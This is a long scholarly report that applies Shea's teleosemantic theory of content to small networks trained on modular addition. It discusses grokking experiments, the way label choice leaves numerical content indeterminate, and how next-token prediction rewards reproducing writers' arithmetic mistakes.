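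The correlations must also fit the steps by which the system works. In ALCOVE, the network that sorts objects into boxes, the middle-layer nodes correlate with both individual objects and their categories. Shea takes them to represent the individual objects, because the network gets from perceptual features to a category by way of the individual object. Taking them to represent categories would leave out that step.

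Content can also rest on a structural correspondence, which is a mapping that preserves relations. The mapping from points on a map to towns, for example, preserves distances. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Shea supposes that the rat plans a route by running through sequences of these cells and choosing the shortest, so that one cell activating another serves as a proxy for the nearness of their places. A structural correspondence gives content when later processing is sensitive to the relation between the internal states, the matching relation in the world matters to the task, and the correspondence directly explains success.

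### Operands and sums

An operand feature easily meets the correlation condition. At any one frequency, each of the 113 symbols has its own position on the circle, because 113 is prime. When the first symbol is at the position for 50, the probability that its index is 50 rises from 1/113 to 1. Any explanation of the network's success must include this correlation, because the network needs information about both operands to find the answer. The ten directions in the MLP layer meet the condition for the sum in the same way. Their activity shows which of the 113 groups of pairs the input belongs to, and the output scores depend on that activity.

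Requiring a feature to help explain why the answer is right is already a better test than correlation, because it excludes the difference features in the network that Lin studied.

It is less clear whether the circle also counts as a structural correspondence. Shea denies that honeybee dances do, even though their angles vary systematically with the direction of the nectar, because a bee responds to one dance at a time and never uses the relation between two. Likewise, the positions of 50 and 51 on the circle are systematically related, but the network does not use the position of 51 when it adds 50 and 70. It does use the positions of 50 and 70 together, so one could define a relation that holds among three positions when the third angle is the sum of the other two, and map it onto the relation between two numbers and their sum.

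In his replies to reviewers, Shea distinguishes this sort of match from structural representation. In his terms, a computation has computational structure if its steps mirror a process in the world. In a structural representation, later processing uses the relation between the parts. Adding angles seems to be a case of computational structure. A Pizza network does respond to a relation between its operands, since its signal weakens as their positions move apart, but this relation doesn't help it get right answers. The circle's content, if it has any, therefore probably rests on UE information, though the difficulties that follow arise on either basis.

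### The sum and the output token

A program computed the sums in the table, but the loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the token the program wrote down. When the inputs are 50 and 70, the same corrections that made activity in the ten directions a more reliable indicator that the modular sum is 7 also made that activity more effective at producing token 7.

By the standard Shea applies to the frog, the token seems to have a better claim than the sum to being what the activity represents. The loss fell because the activity raised the score of token 7, and token 7 was the label. Explaining this in terms of the sum requires one more fact, that this table pairs a sum of 7 with token 7. Changing one thing at a time also favors the token. Shifting the labels changes what the network learns, even though the sums stay the same. Renaming the numbers without changing the tokens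 has no effect on training.

However, most of the pairs that sum to 7 had no label in training, and the network still answers 7 for nearly all of them. On Shea's theory, an explanation has to cover how the network produces an outcome from a range of inputs (robustness) as well as how that outcome became stable. The labelled and unlabelled pairs share a sum, so the sum belongs in the explanation of robustness even though the loss depends on it only indirectly.

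"The sum is 7" is also a description, whereas "produce token 7" is an instruction. On Shea's definitions, a state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C is part of the direct explanation of how the system performs its task. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining is part of that explanation in a way that does not depend on the state's producing C. The ten directions help to produce the token but do not produce the sum, so they could have directive content about the token and descriptive content about the sum. Shea allows one state to have both. For example, a motor command to raise an arm instructs the arm and also informs the muscles that keep the body balanced, which tense before the arm has moved.

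But the arm command has two uses, while the adder's ten directions are used only to set the scores. Shea's rough practical test for such cases is to strengthen or weaken a correlation and see how much the chance of success changes. The test can't distinguish the two candidates here, because noise that weakens the activity's correlation with the sum weakens its correlation with the right token by the same amount.

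The reasoning about ALCOVE gives some support to the view that the MLP directions represent the sum, because it suggests assigning different contents to different stages, with the output scores representing the token to produce. But many objects in ALCOVE share a category, so describing its middle layer by category would omit a distinction that the network makes. Describing the adder's middle layer by token omits nothing, because each sum corresponds to exactly one token. Shea also treats the preference for different contents as a soft constraint, and allows several parts of the visual system to represent the same location.

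Requiring the most direct explanation therefore does not settle whether the feature represents the sum or the token. The two could be told apart only if the same feature had a second use with different output tokens, or if several sums shared one token. Neither is true in a single table of 113 answers, though language models may have cases of the first kind.

### The relabelling result

So far this report has used "the sum is 7" to refer to the number 7. But the training data contain only token indices, and the experimenters' way of numbering the tokens is one of many under which the network's outputs are correct sums. This follows from the addition table alone, without any experiment.

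Choose three whole numbers k, s and t between 0 and 112, with k not zero. Take the first operand with index a to stand for the number ka + s, the second operand with index b to stand for kb + t, and the output with index c to stand for kc + s + t, all modulo 113. Adding the two operands under this reading gives

(ka + s) + (kb + t) = k(a + b) + s + t

The right-hand side is the number assigned to the output token c exactly when c = a + b modulo 113, so no line of the addition table changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The table below shows some readings of the line in which tokens 50 and 70 give token 7.

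| Reading | First operand | Second operand | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, s = 0, t = 0 (the experimenters' labels) | 50 | 70 | 7 | 50 + 70 = 120 = 113 + 7 |
| k = 3, s = 10, t = 20 | 47 | 4 | 51 | 47 + 4 = 51 |
| k = 14, s = 0, t = 0 | 22 | 76 | 98 | 22 + 76 = 98 |
| k = 112, s = 0, t = 0 | 63 | 43 | 106 | 63 + 43 = 106 |

There are 112 choices for k and 113 each for s and t, so there are 112 × 113 × 113 = 1,430,128 equally good assignments of numbers to tokens. If both operands must share one assignment, s equals t and 112 × 113 = 12,656 remain. If the output tokens must share it as well, s has to equal 2s, so s is 0 and 112 assignments remain. The token for 0 is then fixed, because adding any other number to a number changes it, but the token for 1 could still be any of the other 112.

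No other assignments work. Let f, g and h be any rules that assign numbers to the first operand, the second operand and the output, with f(a) + g(b) = h(a + b) for every pair. Setting b to 0 gives h(a) = f(a) + g(0), and setting a to 0 gives h(b) = f(0) + g(b). Combining the three equations gives

f(a + b) − f(0) = (f(a) − f(0)) + (f(b) − f(0))

So f(x) grows by the same amount, k, each time x grows by 1. With f(0) = s and g(0) = t, the three rules take the form above. If k were 0, every token would stand for the same number.

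There are about 10^553 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 112 separately to the first operands, the second operands and the outputs, and the table is consistent with only 1,430,128 of them. It therefore fixes the pattern of addition but not which number any token stands for.

Some apparent facts about the network depend on the labels. On the reading with k = 14, the five frequencies of the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. The relations between frequencies stay the same, so the one that was 42 is still three times the one that was 14. A token's place in the list of inputs doesn't give it a number either. If an experimenter shuffled the places and the starting weights to match, training would go through the same steps, because gradient descent and weight decay apply the same rule to every weight.

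The network can even be read as multiplying instead of adding. Because 227 is prime, squares leave exactly (227 − 1)/2 = 113 different nonzero remainders after division by 227, and the powers of 4 run through all of them before repeating. If the token with index x stands for the remainder of 4 to the power x, then tokens 50, 70 and 7 stand for 34, 108 and 40, and their line in the table becomes 34 × 108 = 40 modulo 227. All these readings share an abstract pattern of combination that 113 objects can have, whether they are remainders under addition, remainders of squares under multiplication or turns of a dial.

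Shea's conditions do not help to choose between the readings. An operand feature correlates exactly as well with 47 on the reading with k = 3 as it does with 50 on the experimenters' reading. The nutrition in the flies the frog ate affected its survival, but numbers affected the network's loss only through the tokens. For structural correspondence, Shea suggests comparing how accurately different assignments of referents preserve the relevant relations when the referents are not yet fixed. All 1,430,128 assignments preserve addition perfectly, so the comparison does not favor any of them.

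### Pairs outside the training set

Relabelling does not change the network's answers, but the objective also leaves some answers undecided. Nanda and colleagues trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, which leaves about 8,939 without a label. Each unlabelled pair could have any of the 113 tokens as its answer, so 113^8939 tables agree with the training data, and only one of them is the addition table. Weight decay may favour some of these tables over others, and experiments have to show which one training reaches.

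Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

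A natural answer is that the person was disposed to say 125. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers infinitely many numbers, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The first objection doesn't apply to the adder, since a researcher can run all 12,769 input pairs. The second does, because if the network's actual answers defined its task, it could never get one wrong.

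The same puzzle arises for the type of output that training stabilized. If the type covers only the labelled pairs, the network's answers to the other 8,939 pairs are neither right nor wrong. If the type is "whatever token the finished network produces", no answer to any pair can be wrong. The network can succeed or fail on an unlabelled pair only if the type is something like "the token for the sum of the two operands".

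Shea's notion of a single underlying reason gives some grounds for describing the network's task as addition. Millikan pointed out that a honeybee dance at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical may never have occurred before, yet it still has the function of sending bees in the matching direction, because evolution shaped bees to respond to the whole system of angles. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses one trigonometric mechanism for labelled and unlabelled pairs, so the ten directions correlate with the sum for the same reason inside and outside the training set. A network that had memorized each training pair separately would have no such common reason, and describing its task as addition would be hard to justify.

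This answer does not completely satisfy a sceptic. If a network with the trigonometric mechanism gets 20 unlabelled pairs wrong, training could still have stabilized "the sum, except on those 20 pairs". Shea replies to similar proposals that causal explanations do not generally mention arbitrary, gerrymandered conditions. Kripke rejected a related appeal to simplicity because simplicity can help to choose between two hypotheses only if there is already a fact about which is true. Shea would say that there is such a fact, because he takes causal explanation to be objective in every science and sees no reason to hold a theory of content to a higher standard. Someone who accepts this for biology has little reason to reject it for the network.

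Training on all 12,769 pairs would remove the gap left by the missing labels. Full training data and a preference for simple rules would both leave the relabelling gap open, because all 1,430,128 readings are addition on every pair.

### Whether the pattern is content enough

One could accept the relabelling result and say that a pattern is all the content one should expect. Shea thinks that simple systems have less determinate contents than human beliefs, and he sees this as a virtue of his theory. He also discusses maps on which unlabelled points refer to places because of their distances from other things on the map. The tokens could refer in the same way, each through its relations to the rest.

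The comparison is imperfect because Shea's map also has a scale, an arrow pointing north and a dot marked "London", and the adder has no equivalent of these. The adder's indeterminacy also differs from the frog's, since an insect can be both a fly and a flying nutritious object but no number is both 50 and 47. Shea suggests that an indeterminate content might be a disjunction of the candidates. For the first operand with index 50, each of the 113 numbers occurs in exactly 12,656 of the assignments, so the disjunction would be "the operand is 0, or 1, or 2", and so on up to 112, which could never be false.

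The response is stronger if it assigns content to the features together. Shea describes a system in the monkey prefrontal cortex that judges either the colour or the motion of a display of dots. One state could represent either that most of the dots are red or that the display is predominantly red, and the content of the state that signals the context is indeterminate in a corresponding way. The choices have to match, because an explanation that mixes them makes no sense. The adder's features are linked in the same way, because choosing k, s and t for the operands also fixes the reading of the output. Under every reading, the three tokens together represent that the third is the result of combining the other two. That content can be false, because if a fault made the network answer 8 to 50 + 70, the answer would be wrong under all 1,430,128 readings.

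Someone who wants a feature to represent the number 50 itself can appeal to the experimenters, who chose the labels and built the network to add. Shea notes that a designer's intentions are an obvious way to make content determinate, though he does not rely on them. The labels do single out the reading with k = 1 and s = t = 0. On this view, training would supply the pattern without anyone's interpretation, and the particular numbers would be derived content. If a second laboratory copied the weights and numbered the tokens by the rule with k = 3, the same features would represent different numbers for its users.

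Connecting the network to the world could settle what its features represent, in place of the labels. Shea holds that the system people and many animals use to estimate quantities represents the number of objects, partly because choosing the larger collection brought rewards across many kinds of collection. The bare adder has never received a collection of objects, but if it were given pictures of 50 and 70 dots, relabelling would not change the number of dots in each.

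A simpler parallel is a logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage means "true" and OR if low voltage means "true". Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* compares two scenarios in which the same gate helps to produce a system's movements. The OR interpretation explains the movement in one and the AND interpretation explains it in the other. The difference comes from what the gate is connected to, since its own organization is the same in both.

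Egan would draw the more general lesson that attributing content to an internal state is a convenient gloss on what the state correlates with and what it does. The gloss helps researchers keep track of these facts but adds nothing to the explanation. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a state could have had a different content, or none, and still be the same kind of state. She does not doubt that the states themselves exist. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe her position as pragmatism about content combined with realism about vehicles.

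The adder supports her on the choice of numbers. Shea could answer her about the frog because blackness and nutrition had different effects on survival. Whether the feature represents 50 or 47 makes no difference to training, so a researcher who says it represents 50 is following a convention. But a researcher cannot choose the pattern for convenience, because almost every other assignment of numbers turns the network's answers into wrong additions.

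Egan could accept this, because her approach gives the mathematical function a system computes a more secure place in the theory than everyday content. Shagrir argues that if the theory leaves out the interpretation that separates AND from OR, mathematical content becomes a gloss too. The adder raises the same difficulty, because its organization is the same whether we describe it as adding modulo 113 or multiplying modulo 227. A defender of Egan's view would have to limit the theory to the abstract pattern or choose between the two operations by how the network is used.

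Egan also argues that researchers can explain a system's success without mentioning content. Shea answers that correlations alone can explain how an organism produces an outcome but not why that outcome counts as a success. For the adder, the history of training explains why an output counts as a success, at least for labelled pairs, because training made token 7 the right answer to tokens 50 and 70. This explanation refers only to tokens, and it would be just as good if nobody had ever assigned them numbers.

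## Training experiments on small networks

The training data don't determine the answers to unlabelled pairs, so only experiments can show how a network will answer them. Researchers have varied the share of pairs used in training, the strength of weight decay, the labels, the starting weights and the rule for updating weights. Several of these choices determine whether the trained network stores a list of answers or computes the sum.

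### Fitting the training pairs long before generalizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI were the first to report a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to other examples. In *Grokking*, they trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables like the addition table. In one run the operation was division modulo 97, where x/y is the residue that gives x when multiplied by y. They trained on half of the 9,312 pairs, and the network got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent. On the other half it improved little until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

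The delay before a network generalizes grows as the training set shrinks. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the entries lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. On some tables, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, a network trained on 95% of the pairs only memorized them.

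In the addition experiment by Nanda and colleagues, accuracy on the held-out pairs caught up with training accuracy after about 10,000 rounds. *ExPLAIND* (2025) repeated the task with a different set-up and found a shorter delay. Training accuracy was near-perfect around step 800, and test accuracy was perfect at step 1,939.

These results matter for Shea's account because training accuracy is the same before and after the change. The description "produces the labelled token for each labelled pair" fits the network at both times, but "produces the token for the sum" fits it only after the change. Success on the training pairs therefore can't show which of the two outcomes training has maintained.

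### What weight decay does once the training pairs are learned

Nanda and colleagues examined their network at earlier points in training to find out when the change happened. They knew which five frequencies the finished network relied on, so they deleted those frequencies from the output scores. If the network still did well on the training pairs, it was relying on stored answers. In a separate test, they kept only those five frequencies, which showed how well the trigonometric method already worked by itself.

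For the first 1,400 rounds, the network fitted the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, the loss stayed flat on both the training and held-out pairs, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly damaged the training answers. The network was giving the same answers by a different mechanism. Accuracy on held-out pairs jumped only between rounds 9,400 and 14,000, as the last of the stored answers disappeared.

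The loss alone does not explain this change, because it hardly moves the weights once the network is nearly certain of its training answers. But weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and the gradient then restores whatever lowers the loss most steeply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports an explanation along these lines by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete and differ in efficiency. An efficient circuit produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. Storing answers takes more weight for every additional pair, whereas the trigonometric method needs about the same weight however many pairs there are.

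Experiments confirmed two further effects that the explanation predicted. In "ungrokking", a network that already generalizes goes back to memorizing when its training continues on too few pairs. In "semi-grokking", a network generalizes late and only in part. The labels used in ungrokking are still correct sums, so correct labels keep a network computing sums only if there are enough of them.

Weight decay is one form of regularization, a technique that discourages overfitting, and other forms can also produce the change. Nanda and colleagues found no generalization on this task without some form of regularization, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also reports delayed generalization with regularizers other than weight decay. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, although in their other experiments it more than halved the data that networks needed. One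 proposed explanation for such runs is that instabilities in training act as a hidden regularizer.

In a later experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons on 75% of the 529 pairs modulo 23. They divide the process differently, into three stages that they describe in terms of two forces, loss reduction and weight decay.

- During memorization, loss reduction dominates and the weights grow. The network first learns pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. Its accuracy on the other training pairs drops to zero before it learns them too.
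- In the first generalization stage, both forces matter. Each neuron has a mixture of the 11 possible frequencies, and weight decay removes all but the strongest. The loss on held-out pairs falls sharply.
- After about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominates and slowly raises accuracy on held-out pairs towards 100%.

This network first adds the weights for its two inputs together, so it gives the same output for 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. In a random split of this size, about seven in ten held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and a network that had only stored answers would get these right. The informative test therefore uses pairs whose mirror image is also missing from the training set. During memorization the network failed completely on these pairs, so the outcome that training maintained at that stage was the labelled token for each training pair, in either order. The memorized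 solution was already a distorted version of the frequency features, which suggests that storing answers and computing sums are less distinct than the difference in test accuracy implies.

### Training with corrupted labels

Every label in these experiments was correct, so the network could match the labels only by giving the correct sums. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 2,000 neurons on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, but replaced the labels of 10% of the training pairs (about 1,020) with random tokens. For example, the label for 50 + 70 might change from 7 to 90. They then varied only the weight decay.

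With no weight decay, the network learned every training label, including the corrupted ones, and got none of the held-out pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned the corrupted labels and also got almost all of the held-out pairs right. At 0.0005, it still generalized well but forgot the corrupted labels. At 0.001, training failed to converge. Every run used the same labels, so they alone did not determine what the network learned to do.

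The run at 0.0001 produced a real example of the kind of rule that the sceptic about addition proposes. The network gives the token for the sum except on about 1,020 listed pairs. Shea would normally reject such exceptions as arbitrary, but here the explanation has to include them because the labels for those pairs caused them. The natural description is that training stabilized both the token for the sum in general and a separate set of stored answers.

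The run at 0.0005 is more surprising. On every round, the loss pushed the network towards 90 for 50 + 70, but the finished network does not give 90. If it treats this pair like the others, it answers 7, which is wrong by the pair's label but correct by the rule that about 9,190 clean pairs helped to maintain. Shea's definition allows this, because an output can have contributed to a system's disposition without succeeding every time. The case also shows that a network can learn a task other than matching its labels.

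The corrupted pairs also bear on whether a feature represents the sum or the token to produce, since the two differ on these pairs. Suppose that, in the network that learned both, the frequency features still have the values for a sum of 7 on the pair 50 + 70, and other neurons supply the 90. This is plausible, because earlier studies of corrupted labels found a generalizing part and a memorizing part in the same network. The features would then match the sum but not the label, which favours the sum as their content. A defender of the other reading can say that the features represent 7 as the token to produce and the rest of the network overrides them. Measuring the features on the corrupted pairs could show whether they behave as supposed, but deciding between the two descriptions would take a further argument about content.

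Early in training, the loss on corrupted pairs falls faster than the loss on clean pairs. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting, for each training pair, the other pairs that have the same label and share an operand. A correct addition table has no such matches, because sums that share one operand, such as 50 + 70 and 50 + 71, have different answers. When 10% of the labels are random, each corrupted pair has about 2 matches on average and each clean pair about 0.2. Small weights respond strongly to these matches. The early weight updates therefore do not favour sums, and the network begins to favour them only later.

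### How the table produces the frequencies

Wang and colleagues also asked why training produces circles. They derived the frequencies from the training distribution, starting with an untrained network with small weights, whereas earlier analyses of training had assumed the frequencies and studied how they grew.

For a fixed first operand x, addition can be drawn as a grid with the second operand along one side and the answer along the other. Each row has one mark, x places to the right of the diagonal, wrapping around at the edge. Multiplying a list of 113 numbers by this grid shifts the list by x places, so applying the grids for x and then y has the same effect as applying the grid for x + y. Certain patterns are only multiplied by a constant under all of these shifts. They are the waves that go around the list a whole number of times, and their frequencies are the ones in the trained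 network.

This matters for training because, while the weights are small, the largest useful part of the gradient consists of these grids multiplied by the weights. Knowing one operand on its own says nothing about the answer, so the simpler parts of the gradient cancel out. Each frequency then evolves separately from the others. For one neuron, let u, v and w be the strengths of a given frequency in its weights for the first operand, the second operand and the output. They are complex numbers, which record the phase of each wave as well as its size. With weight decay λ and a constant C,

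du/dt ≈ C w v̄ − λu

where v̄ is the complex conjugate of v, and similar equations hold for v and w. The first term makes the frequency grow and the second makes it shrink. Since the growth term is a product, a frequency that starts out weak in the neuron grows too slowly to outpace the decay and disappears.

The calculation only approximates early training. Its estimated gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. In a small test with a modulus of 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those the simplified equations gave the same frequency as real training.

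For the table of XOR, an operation on binary digits, with 64 symbols, the same method predicts patterns that take only two values instead of smooth waves, and training produced those patterns. The type of feature therefore depends on the table, so the task helps to explain it. But the derivation uses only the frequencies with which tokens occur together, not any numbers they stand for, so renaming the tokens would relabel the waves without changing how they grow. A table with the right co-occurrence pattern should produce a circle in the embedding whether or not its tokens stand for anything.

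### Which frequencies last

The table explains why there are frequencies but not why one network keeps 14 and 35 while another keeps a different set. He and colleagues studied how a single neuron settles on one frequency. Let α be the strength of a frequency in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the phases of the two waves. While the weights are small,

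dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

A frequency grows faster when it is already strong and when its two waves are aligned, and D moves towards zero. If the waves are aligned and α = √2 β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², so β grows to infinity in a finite time. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold by the time the stronger one becomes infinite. The weights of a real network stay finite, but the equations show how a small initial lead can determine which frequency dominates.

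Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how frequencies compete in the embedding of the whole network. A modulus of 59, for example, has 29 possible frequencies. Random starting weights contain all of them at roughly similar strengths, and only three to five remain after training. In 500 runs that used ten different starting embeddings, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they changed the starting weights to make a chosen frequency much stronger than the rest, it almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. How quickly a frequency grew in the first few steps also helped predict its survival.

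Neither result depends on one frequency being better suited to addition than another. With a prime modulus, renaming the tokens can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so a network that uses frequency 14 can reach the same loss as one that uses 15.

The same is not true of sets of frequencies. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network could not add. With two its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Which frequencies go together also matters. With equal weight on frequencies 1 to 5, the right answer 7 scores 5 and the token next to it scores 4.92. With the five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 23 and 104, at only 2.59. A network can widen a narrow gap by scaling up all its scores, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The task could therefore favour some combinations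 over others, and Ding and colleagues did find that some pairs of frequencies help each other grow while others hold each other back. But a frequency's starting strength, which strongly predicts whether it survives, does not depend on the task.

### Whether the frequencies undergo selection

Ding and colleagues use the phrase "survival of the fittest" to compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. In their analogy, the resources are the embedding dimensions, and weight decay sets how scarce they are. They began with the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, but a simpler linear model described the changes well enough.

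Whether this is the kind of selection that could give a frequency a function depends on the theory. Frequencies do not make copies of themselves, so they fail Kingsbury's test. Garson and Papineau require only that one member of a population persist longer than others because of an effect it had. Applying their view requires choosing a population, and the studies suggest two. One is the frequencies in the whole embedding, most of which disappeared in the study by Ding and colleagues. The other is the frequencies within each neuron. In the study by He and colleagues, all but one of these disappeared, but the network as a whole kept all 11 when trained on the complete table.

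On either choice, a losing frequency would have worked as well for addition as the winning one. In Garson and Papineau's example, by contrast, the rat's brain eliminated the blue-sensitive connection because eating blue things brought no reward. A closer comparison would be a rat with two red-sensitive connections, one of which starts out stronger and crowds out the other. Both would have led the rat to food, so their effect on feeding doesn't explain why the stronger one won. Likewise, if only competition between frequencies mattered, one frequency would survive because it started out stronger.

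But the frequencies also compete with weights that do not contribute to right answers, and in that competition, contributing to right answers does matter. In the corrupted-label experiments, weight growth was concentrated in neurons with one clearly dominant frequency, and the clean pairs drove most of that growth. Weight decay shrank most of the other neurons almost to nothing. Ding and colleagues report that without weight decay, all the frequencies survive and the network does not generalize. A frequency therefore survives partly because it helped to produce right answers, and on Garson and Papineau's theory, helping to produce them can be its function. Being frequency 14 rather than 15 is not part of that function. It also makes little difference to content, because the directions built from any successful set of frequencies indicate the same sums.

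### Changing the learning rule

All of these networks learned by some variant of gradient descent. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, by which they mean the methods for computing each neuron's share of the error and turning that share into weight changes. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on 60% of the pairs modulo 31, with weight decay in most runs.

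The rules that led to generalization all produced the same trigonometric method, but they used different numbers of neurons for it. Ordinary gradient descent with a standard optimizer used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to the same size for every neuron, the network used about 254, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. When they switched to the rescaled rule after a network had generalized, the mechanism spread across the layer within 300 rounds while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The neurons that carry out the computation can therefore change a great deal with little effect on accuracy.

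Other learning rules changed the outcome. Ordinary training works out each neuron's share of the error by tracing it back through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment uses fixed random numbers instead of those weights. Networks trained this way fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 rounds. The same happened with a direct version of feedback alignment, with a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient, and with a rule that adds the same irrelevant component to every correction.

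Sager and colleagues attribute the difference between rules that generalized and those that memorized to weight components that don't affect the training answers. The true gradient does not push in the directions of these components, so weight decay can remove them. A substitute signal can keep pushing in those directions and counteract the decay. At the end of training, the size of these components averaged 5.3 to 8.5 for the rules that generalized and 26 to 135 for those that memorized.

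| What researchers varied | What they found | What it implies about the task function |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training, with correct labels (Power and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues) | Near-perfect answers on the training pairs long before the others | Success on the training pairs fits both stored answers and sums |
| Number of training pairs (*Understanding AI from the Inside*) | A network that generalizes can go back to memorizing if it continues on too few pairs | Correct labels maintain sums only if there are enough of them |
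| Weight decay, with 10% of labels corrupted (Wang and colleagues) | The network memorizes everything, learns both the sums and the corrupted labels, or keeps only the sums | The labels alone do not fix the maintained outcome, which can go against some of them |
| Starting strength of a frequency (Ding and colleagues) | Stronger frequencies survive much more often | The task explains why useful frequencies remain but not which ones |
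| Learning rule (Sager and colleagues) | Some rules generalize with the same method, and others only memorize | Error correction on the same pairs can maintain different outcomes |

### Whether these pressures belong to the feedback

The labels and the loss provide the feedback that Shea's learning clause requires. In most of these experiments, however, something else determined whether the network generalized beyond the labelled pairs, and it is debatable whether that influence counts as part of the feedback.

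There is a good case that weight decay does not count as feedback, because it shrinks each weight in proportion to its size whatever the network answers, and would do so even if the network never answered. If only feedback confers functions, one could conclude that training stabilized only the labelled answers on the labelled pairs. Right answers on other pairs would then be a by-product of weight decay, which does not depend on whether answers are right, and wrong answers on those pairs would not be failures to perform a function.

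However, stabilization in living things also depends on factors that apply regardless of success. Muscle uses energy whether or not an animal catches its prey, and that energy use helps determine which way of hunting persists. Biologists don't take this to mean that hunting has some other function. Weight decay plays a similar role, and it also keeps the feedback going, since the network has to keep producing right answers to keep the weights that produce them.

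The second argument seems better, though it does not show that weight decay is itself feedback. Shea's clause requires only that the consequences of past outputs be part of what explains the present disposition. In a network that generalizes, the mechanism that answers unlabelled pairs is still there because it gave right answers to labelled ones, so a single function can cover both. A drawback is that two networks with the same labels and the same success on them can have different task functions because an experimenter chose a different setting. Similarly, a pigeon that gets food for pecking at a red light will also peck at an orange one, and how far its response extends to other colours depends on its nervous system as well as its rewards.

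Feedback alignment and ordinary gradient descent both use a network's errors to change its weights, so both are learning from feedback. The experiments show that learning from feedback is not enough to maintain sums. On Shea's view, if a network has only memorized the labelled pairs, training gives it the task of answering those pairs, so a wrong answer to an unlabelled pair is not a failure at any task it acquired by learning. Millikan derives learned functions from the function of the learning mechanism, so on her view the same wrong answer is a mistake if the experimenter built the training program to produce a network that adds.

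## What next-token prediction rewards when the text contains sums

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Some of that text contains sums, and some of those sums are wrong. Pretraining trains the model to predict what the writer wrote, whether or not the sum is correct.

### One sum in a text

Suppose a text contains "36+59=95", with each number and sign as one token. Training corrects the model's prediction at every position, but addition helps the model predict only the token after "=", since any number can follow "36+". At that position the loss and gradient are the same as in the adding network, so training raises the score of 95 and lowers every other score.

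Other texts may contain the same sum with a different answer. Here is an invented example. "36+59=" occurs 100 times in the training text. In 97 cases the next token is 95, and in the other three it is 85, the answer people get when they forget to carry the 1. If a model gives 95 a probability of q and gives the rest to 85, its average loss is

−0.97 ln q − 0.03 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.135, when the model gives 95 a probability of 0.97, the rate in the text. A model that gives 95 a probability of 0.999 is closer to the truth about the sum, but its average loss is 0.208. Almost all of that comes from the three mistakes in the text. Its loss on each is 6.9, compared with 3.5 for the model that matches the text.

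The corrections balance when the model gives 95 a probability of 0.97. Each of the 97 right answers pushes the score of 95 up by 0.03, and each of the three mistakes pushes it down by 0.97, so the total is 2.91 in each direction. At 0.999 the average correction is downwards, so next-token prediction penalizes a model for being more accurate than its text. In the experiments with corrupted labels, strong enough weight decay made a network drop the wrong labels, but each wrong label was an isolated exception. Mistakes that recur at a steady rate are a regularity in the text, and predicting them lowers the loss.

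The penalty applies to probabilities, so it doesn't necessarily change the answers users get. A program that always picks the most probable token will print 95 with either model. If the program instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will print 85 about three times in 100 with the model that matches the text, and about once in 1,000 with the other.

Next-token prediction also rewards a model for using information about the writer. Suppose 30 of the 100 sums come from pupils' homework, which contains all three mistakes, and 70 come from textbooks. A model that gives 95 a probability of 0.9 in homework and nearly 1 in textbooks has an average loss of about 0.098, lower than either of the other two. Pretraining here rewards predicting the answer that this kind of writer would give, which may take some arithmetic even when the answer is wrong. The mistake 85 is likely only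 because 6 and 9 make more than 10, so a pupil can forget to carry the 1, which can't happen when adding 36 and 53.

### Williams on tasks and correspondences

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a model that deals only in text can represent anything outside it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued against this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by cable, and an octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. The islanders use some signals to refer to coconuts, but the octopus has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signals to one.

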